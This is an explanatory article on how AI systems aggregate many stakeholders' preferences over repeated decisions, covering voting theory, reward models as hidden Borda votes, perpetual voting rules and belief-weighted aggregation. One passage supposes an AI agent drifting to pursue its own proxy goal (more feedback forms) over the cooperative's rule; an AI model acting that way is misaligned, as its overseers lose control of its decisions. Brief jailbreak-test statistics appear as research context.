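# Aggregating stakeholder preferences over time in AI systems: drift, influence and lock-in

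## What it means for a system to decide for a group over time

Preference aggregation means combining several people's preferences into one decision, as elections and committees do. An AI system does this whenever it makes one choice that applies to many people, and many systems now make such choices repeatedly. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) lists models that moderate online communities, models that help people find common ground on contested public questions, and models that inform decisions about organ exchange, food donation and social services. Chatbots are another example, because companies train them on people's ratings of their answers and can train the next version on newer ratings from users.

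A rule that is sound for a single decision may go wrong when a system uses it repeatedly. People change their minds between decisions, the decisions themselves can change people's minds, and an early choice can become very hard to undo.

### The parts of the problem

A stakeholder is a person or group whose preferences the system ought to take into account. Who counts is open to dispute. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for everyone a system affects, including the general public. A preference profile is the list of all stakeholders' preferences at one time, and an aggregation rule is a procedure that turns a profile into a single decision, ranking or objective.

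Suppose an AI system picks one of two programmes, A or B, each month for the whole of a 100-member cooperative. In January, 60 members prefer A and 40 prefer B. If the aggregation rule is majority vote, the system picks A.

Each month is one period, and the system uses data from each period in the next. At the end of January it collects ratings and attendance figures, updates its estimate of the profile, and applies its rule to the new estimate in February. But only A was on offer in January, so high attendance at A is weak evidence that members wanted A. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* gives the example of a smart pantry that records someone taking Doritos whenever they are available and infers a preference for Doritos, when the person might rather eat something healthier. Habit, fatigue and context also shape behaviour, so a system that learns from behaviour can mistake their effects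 for preferences.

### Voting rules and Arrow's theorem

Voting rules use only rankings and ignore how strongly anyone feels. Under plurality, the option with the most first places wins. Condorcet methods pick the option that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes, if there is one. The Borda count gives each option points for its place in each ranking. With only two options, all of these give the same result as majority vote.

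Majority voting can fail to identify a best option once there are three to choose from. Suppose three members rank programmes A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that no cleverer rule removes the difficulty altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the modern version. For a finite group and more than two options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking meets all of these conditions:

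- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group ranking agrees.
- No single person's strict preferences prevail in every case.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

The last condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the most disputed. Arrow had in mind different profiles that the same people might have. If we instead read the profiles as people's preferences in successive months, independence requires consistency over time. The group's ranking of A and B must stay the same as long as nobody changes their mind about A versus B, even if opinions about C change. The economist Ian Little objected in 1952 that when tastes change we get "a new world and a new order", and that the new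 order need not correspond to the old one.

Arrow regarded his conditions as value judgements, and anyone willing to give one up can avoid the theorem's conclusion. One way to do this works when preferences have a helpful structure. For example, if members disagree only about how much to spend, and each likes a budget less the further it is from their ideal, majority voting among an odd number of members produces a consistent ranking with the median member's ideal at the top. The other way is to use more information than Arrow allowed, either about where options stand in each ranking or about how much people want them.

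### Weighted sums and Harsanyi's theorem

Utility is a number that measures how much someone wants an outcome. Suppose each of the 60 members who prefer A would gain 1 unit from having A rather than B, while each of the 40 who prefer B would gain 2 units from having B. Majority vote still gives A, but adding up utilities gives B, by 80 to 60. A stakeholder weight sets how much one person's utility counts in the sum. Weights can reverse the result again, since A wins if each B supporter's weight is less than three quarters of each A supporter's.

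In 1955, John Harsanyi gave a reason for adding individual utilities rather than combining them in some other way. He assumed that each individual and the group evaluate gambles by expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. He also assumed a Pareto principle, under which a gamble that is at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good for the group, and is better for the group if it is also better for someone. These assumptions imply that the group's evaluation must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

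*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains why with an example of two people, Ann and Bob. In one gamble, a coin toss decides whether both get what they want or neither does. In the other, it decides which one of them gets what they want. Each person has an even chance in both gambles, so by the Pareto principle the gambles are equally good for the group. If satisfying nobody has a value of zero, the first gamble is worth half the value of satisfying both, and the second is worth half the value of satisfying Ann alone plus half the value of satisfying Bob alone. The value of satisfying both is therefore the value of satisfying Ann alone plus the value of satisfying Bob alone.

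Someone who minds inequality may reject the Pareto step, since the first gamble never leaves one person with everything and the other with nothing. Other critics reject expected utility. Amartya Sen accepts the theorem but objects that the sum it produces need not be a sum of well-being, because Harsanyi's utilities come from attitudes to gambles and need not rise in proportion to well-being. If utility were the square root of well-being, the sum would be higher when two people had 5 units of well-being each than when one had 10 and the other none, although total well-being is the same.

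The weights in a weighted sum of stakeholders' preferences depend on how the group already values a state in which one member gets their best outcome and another their worst, compared with the reverse. A designer who writes such a sum into an AI system needs a source for that judgement. Even well-chosen weights can fail if they stay fixed while stakeholders differ in their beliefs or patience.

The two theorems are compatible. Arrow used only rankings because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's. Harsanyi replied that anyone who accepts his premises must act as if people's utilities could be compared, even if they lack the evidence to compare them well.

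### Pooled feedback as a hidden vote

Many developers of AI systems never choose an aggregation rule, and end up with one anyway. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to adapt a chatbot to what people want, annotators compare pairs of answers and say which is better. Developers then fit a reward function, which here gives each answer a number, and train the chatbot to produce answers with high numbers. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that answer y beats answer z depends on the difference between their rewards:

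P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

The model treats disagreement as noise around a shared reward. When annotators want different things, fitting one reward function to all their comparisons amounts to holding an election among them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fitted rewards rank the options in the same order as the Borda count.

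To see what that means, add to the cooperative's two programmes a third, C, which is nobody's favourite. With three options the Borda count gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third. Suppose the 60 rank the programmes A, B, C and the 40 rank them B, A, C. Then A gets 160 points, B gets 140 and C gets none, so A wins. Now let the 40 come to like C better than A:

| Programme | Points from 60 members (A, B, C) | Points from 40 members (B, C, A) | Total |
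|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| C | 0 | 40 | 40 |

B wins, although 60 members still put A first and nobody has changed their mind about A versus B. This violates Arrow's last condition, independence. It also allows manipulation, because the 40 could have got the same result by pretending to prefer C to A. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators who train a reward model have the same incentive to misreport.

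An option's Borda score is its average win rate in comparisons with the other options. In the table's profile, B wins 40% of comparisons with A and all its comparisons with C, an average of 70%. A averages 60% and C averages 20%. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these figures, with every pair compared equally often, gives rewards of roughly 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The fitted model therefore predicts that B beats A about 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

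This result follows from the fitting itself. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. At the best fit, each option's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. The predicted average rises with the option's reward, so ranking options by reward gives the same order as ranking them by average actual win rate. The proof needs unlimited comparisons and a model free to give every answer its own reward. Real reward models meet neither condition, and restricting the reward can produce worse rankings than Borda. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a constructed example in which a reward function that is linear in a few features ranks one option below another even though everyone prefers the first.

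Borda rewards broad acceptability, and Halpern and colleagues note the classic complaint that it favours bland options over divisive ones. It can also disadvantage a minority with a great deal at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot that learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but deprives poorer students of information they badly need. Maximising the sum of utilities would have kept the grants in. Comparisons can't in general recover that sum, however many a company collects, because they don't record how much anyone cares. Borda ignores strength of feeling, and whether that is a fault depends on the case, since a rule that favours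 whoever feels most strongly has dangers of its own.

The same researchers found signs of hidden aggregation in real data. In the dataset they used, some annotators had judged which answers were more helpful and others which were less harmful. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of the prompts, and one trained only on the helpfulness comparisons did so for 52.4%. A model trained on both sets did so for 25.1%, although nobody had chosen that compromise.

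Small engineering decisions change the voting rule. Some developers replace the annotators' split on each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting the reward. As Halpern and colleagues explain, this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. In the table's profile, A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so this data-cleaning step makes A the winner again. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, make the general point that the choice of loss function, the measure of error that training minimises, determines which voting rule a reward model follows. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, find implicit aggregation beyond chatbots too, in learned auctions and in ranking systems that learn from clicks.

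Designers can choose the rule deliberately. Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to posts, estimates a note's quality after subtracting the part of its ratings that the raters' political leanings explain. A note therefore needs support from people who usually disagree, and a large bloc on one side is not enough. Freedman favours explicit rules because people can inspect them, argue about them and change them.

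### Drift, influence and lock-in

Back to the cooperative with its two programmes and its majority vote. Over a year, three things could distort the outcome.

- **Preference drift:** members' circumstances change until 55 of them prefer B, but the system still works from January's survey and keeps picking A.
- **Influence:** months of A lead ten B supporters to prefer A, which they would not have done had the system done nothing, and the system takes the new 70–30 split as approval.
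- **Lock-in:** the cooperative sells the equipment that B needs, so when 55 members later want B, switching has become very hard.

All three leave the same record, A every month, but they call for different remedies. A fresh survey would correct the first. It would not help with the second, because it would accurately show a 70–30 split, and it may not help with the third, because everyone may already know what the members want.

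Drift is the broadest of these ideas. It covers any change over time in what stakeholders want, whatever the cause. Influence is the part of that change that would not have happened had the system done nothing. If support for A rises from 60 to 70 members but would have reached 64 had the system done nothing, the system's influence accounts for 6 of the 10 added members. Influence is hard to measure because nobody observes the 64. Lock-in means that an early value, belief or rule stays in force and has become very hard to change, whether or not anyone's preferences have moved. Freedman imagines that the researchers who met at Dartmouth in 1956 to found the field of AI had succeeded at once and built a widely used system around the values of their day. People now would find those values repressive, and the system's continued use would hold them to a moral consensus they had left behind.

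A system's decision can change even when the members' preferences do not. Suppose that in June the system switches from A to B. Perhaps 55 members now prefer B, and majority vote is working as it should. Or the split may still be 60–40, but the managers have replaced majority vote with the sum of utilities, which gave B by 80 to 60. Or the members' preferences and the official rule may both be unchanged, but the AI agent has begun to pursue something else, such as whichever programme brings in more feedback forms. This last fault is called goal drift, and it is distinct from drift in the stakeholders' preferences.

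If the cooperative has written its rule down, someone can tell these cases apart by surveying the members and applying the rule by hand. If the rule gives A but the system picked B, either the system or its estimate of the profile is wrong. Pooled feedback makes this check much harder, because the rule then depends partly on which comparisons annotators see. In the three-programme example, B led because it beat C easily, so a company that showed annotators C less often could put A back on top even if nobody had changed their mind or decided to change the rule.

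## Fairness across a sequence of decisions

Suppose that 60 members of the cooperative prefer programme A, 40 prefer programme B, and nobody changes their mind for ten months. A monthly majority vote picks A every time, so the same 40 members never get the programme they want. Any single decision has to disappoint one side, but over ten months the group can choose A in some months and B in others, so it needs some view about how many months each side should get.

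### Three ways to share ten months

A member's satisfaction is the number of months in which they get the programme they prefer. Majority vote gives each A supporter a satisfaction of 10 and each B supporter 0. It also produces the highest possible total, 600, because an A month satisfies 60 people and a B month only 40.

Adding up utilities would not produce turn-taking either. With the utilities used earlier, the sum favours B every month, so B would win all ten times. Each month's sum is calculated separately, so the winner stays the same as long as preferences do.

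Nash welfare, which takes its name from the mathematician John Nash, is the product of everyone's satisfaction instead of the sum. If the system picks A in a of the ten months, the product is

a^60 × (10 − a)^40

With a = 10 the product is zero, because 40 of its factors are zero. It is largest at a = 6, so the best schedule has six A months and four B months, which matches each side's share of the membership. Moving one more month from A to B would raise 40 members from 4 to 5 but lower 60 members from 6 to 5, and the product would fall to about 13% of its maximum. Moving a month from B to A instead would reduce it to about 10%.

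Another approach changes the members' voting weights. Everyone starts with a weight of 1. After each decision, the losers' weights rise by 1 and the winners' weights return to 1. A wins the first month by 60 to 40. The B supporters then have a weight of 2 each, so B wins the second month by 80 to 60. In the third month the A supporters have a weight of 2 each, and A wins by 120 to 40. The programmes keep alternating, and each gets five months.

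| Rule | A months | B months | Total satisfaction | Satisfaction of the worst-off member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 10 | 0 | 600 | 0 |
| Nash welfare | 6 | 4 | 520 | 4 |
| Weights that rise with each loss | 5 | 5 | 500 | 5 |

Under majority vote, fairness means an equal vote on each occasion, and past losses don't entitle anyone to a later win. Nash welfare gives each side turns in proportion to its size. The weight rule limits how long people wait, and its even split is partly a result of the particular bloc sizes. A losing bloc's weight climbs until it can outvote the other bloc, so any minority of more than a third wins every second month. A bloc of 34 members therefore gets as many turns as a bloc of 49, while a bloc of 33 gets one month in three and a bloc of 10 gets one in ten.

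### Perpetual voting

*Perpetual Voting* (Lackner, 2020) introduced a general framework for voting rules that take past decisions into account. A perpetual voting rule uses the current ballots and the record of past ballots and winners to choose one winner. In the paper's opening example, five friends have dinner together every week. Three prefer French food and two prefer Indian, so a 60–40 split of restaurants seems fair. The framework also covers harder cases, where the options and even the topics change from round to round. Voters mark every option they approve of, so in each round a voter is either satisfied or not.

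The weight rule above, which Lackner called Perpetual Reset, is one of the eight rules he proposed and checked against three axioms.

**Simple proportionality** applies when voters' preferences never change and each voter approves exactly one option. It requires that, after as many rounds as there are voters, each option has won in proportion to its support. In the cooperative, A must therefore win 60 of 100 months and B must win 40. Perpetual Reset gives each option 50 months, so it fails.

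**Independence of unanimous decisions** means that adding a decision on which everyone agrees must not change any other result. Perpetual Reset also fails this requirement. After A wins the first month, the B supporters have a weight of 2. Suppose the managers then hold a vote on mending the roof, which everyone wants. All 100 members win that vote, so all weights return to 1, and A wins the next programme vote by 60 to 40. The managers could make A win every month by holding such a vote before each programme vote.

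A voting rule has **bounded dry spells** if the number of rounds in a row that a voter can lose has a limit that depends only on the size of the group. Perpetual PAV (proportional approval voting) has no such limit. It gives each voter a weight of 1 divided by one more than their number of wins. Over the cooperative's ten months, it produces six A's and four B's. But suppose the members first make 100 unanimous decisions. Everyone then has a weight of 1/101, and each further win lowers it only slightly. A would win the next 51 programme votes before B won one, and more unanimous decisions would make B's wait even longer.

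| Rule | Simple proportionality | Independence of unanimous decisions | Bounded dry spells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting (here the same as majority vote) | No | Yes | No |
| Perpetual PAV | Yes | No | No |
| Perpetual Nash (makes the product so far as large as possible) | Yes | No | No |
| Perpetual Reset | No | No | Yes |
| Perpetual Quota | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perpetual Consensus | Yes | Yes | Yes |

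Perpetual Consensus is the only one of the eight rules that passes every test. After each round everyone gains 1 unit of weight, and the winners together lose as many units as there are voters. Voters whose weight is zero or below sit out the round. When A wins, its 60 supporters lose about 1.67 units each, and when B wins, its 40 supporters lose 2.5 each. A unanimous decision leaves the weights unchanged, because everyone loses exactly the unit they gain. In the cooperative, the first five winners are A, B, A, B and A. All weights are then back at 1 and the cycle repeats, so over ten months A wins six times and B wins four.

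The dry-spell guarantees are weak for large groups. Lackner proved that under Perpetual Reset, the longest possible losing streak for any voter in a group of n is 2n − 3 rounds. For 100 members voting monthly, that is 197 months, or more than 16 years. His bound for Perpetual Consensus, (n² + 3n)/4, comes to 2,575 months. These are worst cases, and with two stable blocs the waits are short. Still, a guarantee of one win every 16 years gives a member little reason to keep taking part.

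Some stronger guarantees are impossible for any rule. One is that every voter wins at least their quota of decisions, rounded down. A voter's quota is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest share of voters who agree on an option that this voter approves. An A supporter's quota grows by 0.6 a month, so after ten months it is 6. Perpetual Quota weights voters by how far their satisfaction lags behind their quota. To see why no rule can always meet the guarantee, consider eight members and three yes-or-no decisions, with each member holding a different one of the eight possible combinations of views. Half the group supports each option, so everyone's quota is 1.5 and everyone should win at least once. But whatever the group decides, one member holds the opposite view on all three questions and wins nothing.

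Lackner also ran 10,000 simulations in which 20 voters, split into blocs of 14 and 6, made 20 decisions. He measured how many voters had received their quota and how unequally influence was spread. Perpetual Quota usually did best across this and other set-ups, and approval voting did badly in almost all of them. Such simulations can show how a rule distributes wins, but they can't test whether people would accept the result.

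In a follow-up also titled *Perpetual Voting*, Lackner and Maly (2021) compared the simplest cases of perpetual voting to apportionment, the division of parliamentary seats among parties, and found an unexpected link between Perpetual Consensus and a method devised by the logician Gottlob Frege. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) distinguishes weights based on how often a voter has lost from weights based on how often they have won. The weights in Perpetual PAV depend only on wins.

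### Scoring a whole history

An AI system that serves a group may do much more than hold votes, so it helps to have a way to score any record of decisions. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, propose one. They call a system temporally pluralistic if it reflects different stakeholders' values at different times. Their scoring scheme has three parts:

- The **status function** takes the history up to some moment and gives each stakeholder a number for how good it has been for them. In the cooperative this could be each member's satisfaction so far.
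- The **filter function** picks the moments at which to take stock.
- The **extended aggregation function** turns all the status numbers from those moments into a single score.

Comparing two schedules, AAAAAABBBB and ABABAABABA, shows what the filter does. Each contains six A's and four B's. The score is the product of everyone's satisfaction at every moment the filter selects.

A long-term evaluation uses only the final status. Both schedules end with 6 for the A supporters and 4 for the B supporters, so they score the same.

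A periodic evaluation scores a schedule at regular intervals. With an interval of five months, AAAAAABBBB scores zero because the B supporters have had nothing by the end of month five. The other schedule splits those five months 3 to 2, so it gets a positive score.

An anytime evaluation assesses fairness after every decision. It cannot distinguish between schedules here if the aggregation function is a product. One side always has zero after the first month, so that month's product is zero, and multiplying the monthly products gives every schedule a score of zero. Klassen and colleagues warn that a high anytime score may be impossible to achieve for some aggregation functions. Adding the monthly products instead of multiplying them would solve the problem in this case.

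The scheme comes from an earlier fairness paper by an overlapping team, *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023). The paper compares two plans for delivering 80,000 doses of vaccine to two countries. Under one plan, the first country receives 20,000 doses a month for two months, and then the second country does. Under the other, each country receives 10,000 doses a month for four months. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses under either plan, so the plans are equally fair when evaluated over the long term. But people who get the vaccine early may avoid illness in the meantime, which is a reason to assess fairness more often.

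Choosing an aggregation function also means choosing whether to treat the same person at different times as separate individuals. Klassen and colleagues illustrate their scheme with an assistant that books restaurants for a group of friends, with a checkpoint after every ten meals. They multiply the numbers as though each friend were a different person at each checkpoint. A friend who does badly in the first ten meals therefore permanently lowers the score, even if later meals make up for it. Someone who thinks later gains can fully compensate the same person would first combine each friend's numbers over time.

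### Why fair rules need memory

In the cooperative's second month, the members' preferences and the options are the same as in the first, so a system that considers only the present must either repeat its first choice or choose at random. Over ten months, a lottery that picks A with a probability of 60% gives six A's and four B's on average, but it produces exactly that split only about 25% of the time, and B gets two months or fewer about one time in six. Lackner also tested a random rule, and it shared wins less fairly than most of the perpetual rules. If a chatbot gives each kind of answer as often as people in the population would, it too balances its answers only on average.

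Alamdari and colleagues describe fairness over time as non-Markovian, meaning it depends on the history as well as the present state. They address this by adding a record of the past to the state. A system that keeps each member's running total from month to month can again use standard planning and learning methods.

The record can become very large. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, point out that the number of values a running total can take grows with every period, and that the numbers for different people multiply. After ten months each member's satisfaction is one of 11 values, so a system that treats 100 members as individuals has 11^100 conceivable records. A learning system can't meet more than a tiny fraction of them in training. Kumar and Yeoh suggest letting the past fade:

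new record = γ × old record + latest utility

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and nobody gains more than 1 unit a period, no one's record can exceed 10, however long the system runs. In the experiments, a learning agent found fair policies when records faded, but systematically failed to find them with complete records as the horizon grew.

Fading also changes what newcomers receive. Suppose Alice is the only participant for ten rounds and gets 1 unit each time, and then Bob joins. A system that counts every past round in full and favours whoever has received less would give Bob the next ten rounds. Kumar and Yeoh think this may be unfair to Alice, because she took nothing from Bob while he was absent. With fading at γ = 0.9, Bob gets five rounds in a row before Alice gets another.

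The same arithmetic would halve the compensation due to someone who had been present throughout and lost ten times. Kumar and Yeoh support fading with evidence that people forgive old wrongs more readily than recent ones, but this evidence doesn't settle whether those who suffered a wrong should lose their claim. They accept that complete records suit areas such as long-term health or education funding, where past disparities matter. A better record might distinguish rounds a member lost from rounds they missed. Lackner left absent voters and newcomers as an open problem, and *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes artificial delegates for voters who don't turn out.

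### What a system can compute

A system can usually plan a better schedule of decisions when it knows all preferences in advance. The survey *Temporal Fairness in Multiwinner Voting* (Elkind, Obraztsova and Teh, 2023) separates offline problems, where the system knows all preferences before the first decision, from online ones, where they arrive round by round. It also separates preferences that stay fixed from those that change between rounds.

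When preferences are fixed, fairness can be easier to achieve over a sequence of decisions than in a single election. Elkind and colleagues give the example of proportional justified representation. It requires, roughly, that a group with a fifth of the voters and enough options in common gets at least a fifth of the results, each approved by at least one of its members. A simple greedy algorithm guarantees this in perpetual voting with fixed preferences, while electing a whole committee at once requires a fairly sophisticated one. Whether other kinds of fairness also become easier is largely an open question.

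Finding the best plan for a whole sequence of decisions is often computationally hard. *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (Lackner, Maly and Nardi, 2023) studies groups that decide several issues, together or in sequence. Maximising total satisfaction is easy, because the group can settle each issue separately. Maximising the satisfaction of the worst-off voter is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. Proportional approval voting is also NP-hard when it plans all issues at once, as are broad families of similar rules. Their sequential versions, which choose the best option for each issue given the earlier results, are quick to compute but may miss the best overall plan.

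These results are about the worst case. With two blocs and ten months, a system can find the best schedule by checking 11 possibilities. The problem becomes difficult when there are many issues and members split into different groups from one issue to the next.

### Hiding satisfaction to gain weight

If past losses bring more influence, members have a reason to pretend they lost. Suppose the vote on the roof comes before any programme vote, when everyone has a weight of 1. If all 100 members honestly support the repair, Perpetual Reset leaves their weights at 1 and A wins the programme vote by 60 to 40. If 21 of the B supporters instead pretend to oppose the repair, it still passes, by 79 to 21, but they count as losers and their weight rises to 2. B then wins the programme vote by 61 to 60.

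Perpetual Consensus passes the test on unanimous decisions, but it doesn't prevent this, because the false votes mean the decision is no longer unanimous. The 79 recorded winners each drop to a weight of about 0.73, the 21 others each rise to 2, and B wins by about 56 to 44. If A's supporters also vote falsely, the repair may fail even though everyone wants it. In a system that infers satisfaction from ratings, a member could do the same by giving a poor rating to a month they enjoyed.

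Lackner and colleagues call this free-riding. They proved that it can benefit a voter under every rule in the two broad families they studied, and under the sequential versions of those rules, except the rule that maximises total satisfaction. Under that rule, the result on one issue has no effect on the others. Within these families, any rule that tries to share wins more evenly is therefore open to free-riding. Rules differ in how vulnerable they are. Lackner singles out Perpetual Reset as an extreme case, because a single win erases all the weight a voter has built up.

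Free-riding can also backfire. In one of the constructed examples, five voters decide five issues, and the system always helps the worst-off voter if it can. A voter who reports honestly wins three issues. By falsely opposing a popular option on the second issue, the voter gains enough priority to win the third. That win lowers their priority, so they lose the fourth and fifth issues and end with two wins instead of three.

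To find out how often lying harms the liar, Lackner and colleagues simulated 1,000 elections with 20 voters and 20 issues, and considered lies by one voter on one issue. Among the lies that made a difference to the liar, an average of 3.7% did harm under sequential proportional approval voting, and 17.2% did under a sequential rule that puts the worst-off first, then the next worst-off, and so on. They conclude that free-riding is less tempting than it seems. That is a generous reading, since the lies that made a difference helped the liar about 96% of the time under the first rule and 83% under the second.

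They also argue that a free-rider needs full information about everyone's views on later issues to work out whether a lie will help, and that even then the problem is computationally hard for many rules. This protects groups whose agenda keeps changing, but it does little for the cooperative, where the same 60–40 vote comes up every month and anyone can predict it. A large membership would protect the cooperative more, because a single member of a large group rarely changes the outcome and would have to recruit others. In a small group, the others may notice the lie and resent it.

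### When some months matter more

Counting wins assumes that all months matter equally. Suppose September is worth ten times as much to every member as any other month, so each side can get up to 19 units over the ten months. Maximising the product of utilities gives A September and one other month, for 11 units, and gives B the remaining eight months, for 8 units. The fair split is now two months to eight, rather than the six to four it was when all months were equal.

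If only the B supporters care so much about September, the best schedule gives them only September and A the other nine months. Lackner suggests this kind of compromise for future rules, in which a group decides in favour of those who find an issue critical and gives the others priority later.

Using the product does not require comparing one member's units with another's. If all the B supporters multiplied their numbers by ten, the product for every schedule would rise by the same factor and the best schedule would stay the same, whereas the schedule with the highest sum of utilities could change. Each member must still say how their own months compare with one another and what outcome counts as zero for them. Approval ballots and counts of wins don't contain this information. Elkind and colleagues suggest further research on voters who attach different importance to different periods, and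 expect that richer ballots would improve outcomes but make computation harder.

Asking members which months matter most gives them another opportunity to misreport. A limited budget can restrain them, since a member who puts more on September has less for other months. The economist Alessandra Casella's storable votes work this way, letting people save votes on minor decisions and use them on major ones. Lackner objects that a minority then gets its fair share only if its members are good at deciding when to use their votes.

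## Why fixed weights fail when beliefs and patience differ

Perpetual voting rules change members' weights so that losers get a turn. A group may need changing weights even if it has no interest in taking turns. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up utilities with fixed weights, but assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to future events. Decisions over many periods also depend on patience, or how much people care about later periods compared with the present. A system with fixed weights can miss a plan that all stakeholders would prefer when their beliefs differ. If their patience differs, the system can also make a plan and later abandon it, even though nobody has changed their mind.

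### A bet on the colour of a cake

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) imagine a robot that must divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half a cake and 0 from none. They have not seen the cake yet. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that it is red and a 10% chance that it is green. Bob's probabilities are the other way round. Neither of them cares what colour it is.

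Suppose Alice and Bob tell the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 units from this instruction, compared with 20 if the robot cut the cake in half. Both therefore prefer the instruction, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

A robot that maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights can't carry out this bet. Let Alice's weight be r and Bob's 1 − r. Once the robot sees the cake, giving it all to Alice scores 30r, giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and halving it scores 20. The robot therefore halves the cake whenever r is between 1/3 and 2/3. Above 2/3 it gives Alice the whole cake whatever the colour, and below 1/3 it gives Bob the whole cake. At exactly 2/3 it is indifferent between halving the cake and giving it all to Alice, so it could let the colour break the tie, but Bob would still never get more than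 half. For any r, at least one of them expects 20 units or less.

### How beliefs change the weights

A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history of observations. It is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one stakeholder without being worse for another, with each stakeholder judging by their own beliefs. Critch and Russell proved that for any Pareto-optimal policy there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ such that, at every step, the policy maximises

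w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂

P₁ is the probability, under the first stakeholder's initial beliefs, of everything the system has since observed, given the actions it took. E₁ is the utility this stakeholder would now expect after updating their own beliefs on those observations. P₂ and E₂ are the same quantities for the other stakeholder. The formula extends to any number of stakeholders.

In the cake example, Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so Alice now has 90% of the total weight. With these shares as the new weights, giving Alice the whole cake scores 27, halving it scores 20 and giving it all to Bob scores 3.

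The proof starts before anyone has observed anything. Because the system can choose at random between policies, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the utilities that the stakeholders expect at that point. Suppose a single decision-maker is unsure whether Alice's view of the world is right, in which case only her utility counts, or Bob's is, in which case only his does. If the decision-maker's probabilities for the two cases equal the starting weights, this person ranks all policies by the same weighted sum. They would update those probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence came in, so the weights have to change in the same way. The algebra is the same as in ordinary learning, but here accurate predictions give more influence to a person's wishes as well as their opinions. If the stakeholders share the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal and the weights stay fixed,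 as in Harsanyi's theorem.

Mild disagreements can add up to large shifts in weight over many periods. Suppose the cooperative's two blocs start with equal weight. Each month the A supporters think the chance of rain on the day of the programme is 60%, and the B supporters think it is 40%. Each wet day multiplies the A supporters' weight relative to the B supporters' by 1.5, and each dry day divides it by 1.5. After five wet days in a row the A supporters have 88% of the weight, and after ten they have 98%. This happens even if the rain affects nothing else that anyone cares about.

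The theorem assumes that the stakeholders know one another's beliefs and still disagree. Critch and Russell call this assumption critical, because Alice should reconsider her own belief when she learns that Bob is 90% sure of green. They also assume that the stakeholders settle the policy in advance and that the system remembers everything it observes.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, explains why people might want such a system. Two nations may be deciding whether to share a very powerful AI system or build one each, or a couple may be buying a household robot. If the nations find sharing unattractive, they may end up in an arms race that leaves both less time for safety. A policy with an implicit bet can make sharing more attractive to everyone. If Alice and Bob could each get 25 units separately, both would reject the equal split but accept the bet.

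### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Alice and Bob each expect 27 units from the bet, or 54 between them, but no division of the cake yields more than 40. The bet gives one of them 30 and the other nothing, so under any single estimate of the colour, the expected total is 30 from the bet and 40 from the equal split. Someone who thought the two colours equally likely would expect the bet to give Alice and Bob 15 each, which is worse for both than the equal split.

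Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects to treating this kind of agreement as binding. The Pareto principle applies whenever people prefer the same option, even if their reasons differ. Mongin calls agreement on incompatible grounds spurious unanimity. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

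In 2004, the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed a narrower principle: a group must follow its members' unanimous preferences only when they agree on the relevant probabilities. They showed that a group following this principle averages its members' beliefs and separately adds up their utilities. With equal weights, such a group would put the chance of a red cake at 50% and cut the cake in half.

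Whether the bet is acceptable depends partly on what the system knows. If the robot has good evidence that the cake is red, accepting Bob's side of the bet takes advantage of his ignorance. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, notes that such bargains are bad for the group when the system is better informed than the people it serves, and suggests trying to bring their beliefs into agreement instead. The case for the bet is stronger when nobody is better informed, the parties understand what they are agreeing to, and the alternative is no shared system. A public service whose users never agreed to any contract has a much weaker case for taking influence away from people who predict badly, who may simply have had less access to information.

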